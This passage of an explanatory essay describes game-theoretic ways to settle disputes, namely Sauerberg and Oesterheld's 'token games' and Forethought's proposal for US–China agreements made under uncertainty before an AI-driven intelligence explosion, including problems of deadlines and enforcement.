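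They can still agree to settle the dispute with a "token game". Each secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers at the same time. They have already agreed what to do for each combination of words, sometimes with the help of a lottery.

| What the countries write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both write "announce"** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
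| **Only the first writes "navy"** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Both write "navy"** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If both write "navy", for example, they toss a coin to decide whether both send their navies or both merely announce, for an average payoff of −4. Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so each country has the same incentives as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. On that assumption, neither country is worse off, whatever they would have done otherwise. Neither has to compare its gains with the other's or imagine changing places.

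The method can't end the dispute in which Row and Column each hold out for a more favorable contract. A token game can't help two players when two or more of the outcomes they might reach are already efficient, unless some available outcome is at least as good for both players as all of these. In that dispute, three of the four outcomes are efficient, and the players disagree about which is best.

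If Row and Column could both prove what they would have done without an agreement, they could promise to cooperate whenever both would have held out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can jointly replace bad outcomes this way in quite general settings. But their result takes the players' original choices as given. If Row and Column knew about the promise beforehand, each would have less to lose by holding out.

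### Deals made before anyone knows the outcome

A veil of ignorance can also be real. Fire insurance can benefit everyone who buys it only if they buy it before they know whose house will burn down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the possible effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly everything people can. Its example is the United States and China before an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress.

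Suppose each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each country as getting 100 units for sure, because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on this scale. An agreement to split the resources would give each 5,000.

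Both governments can want this deal while knowing exactly who they are and caring only about their own countries. Behind an imagined veil they would also choose an equal split, but they would ignore their own estimates of who will win. If the United States had a 95 percent chance of winning, the gamble would be worth about 6,300 units to it, so it would refuse an equal split and ask for more. Someone imagining an equal chance of being either country would still choose 5,000 units each. Forethought calculates that both governments would accept an equal split only if each country's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

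The parties don't have to set aside their values, either. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava is strongly motivated to do good if there are objective moral facts, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on this. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if a trusted judge eventually decides there are such facts, and that Ava will pay Ben if the judge decides there aren't. They can make this deal because they know their values differ. Behind a veil that hid their values, neither would know which side of the bet to take.

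Such deals also have a deadline. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has no reason to insure against losing and no longer wants a deal it would have accepted a year earlier. This creates pressure to sign before people have thought carefully. Forethought worries that people might later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. It suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal, limiting the share of future resources they can stake, and allowing an arbiter to cancel agreements that were clearly unwise from the start.

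Enforcement is harder, because Row's contract would have an outside enforcer but two great powers have nobody above them. Real uncertainty about who will win gives both countries a reason to sign a deal, but the winner will need some other reason to keep it. That country would gain a great deal by taking everything, and sanctions would no longer frighten it. Forethought considers letting both countries grow in step, so that neither can win with a single betrayal and each can punish small ones. It also considers AI systems that would carry out the agreement even against the country that built them, and a jointly built force strong enough to police both. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something of this kind could work, but it isn't confident.
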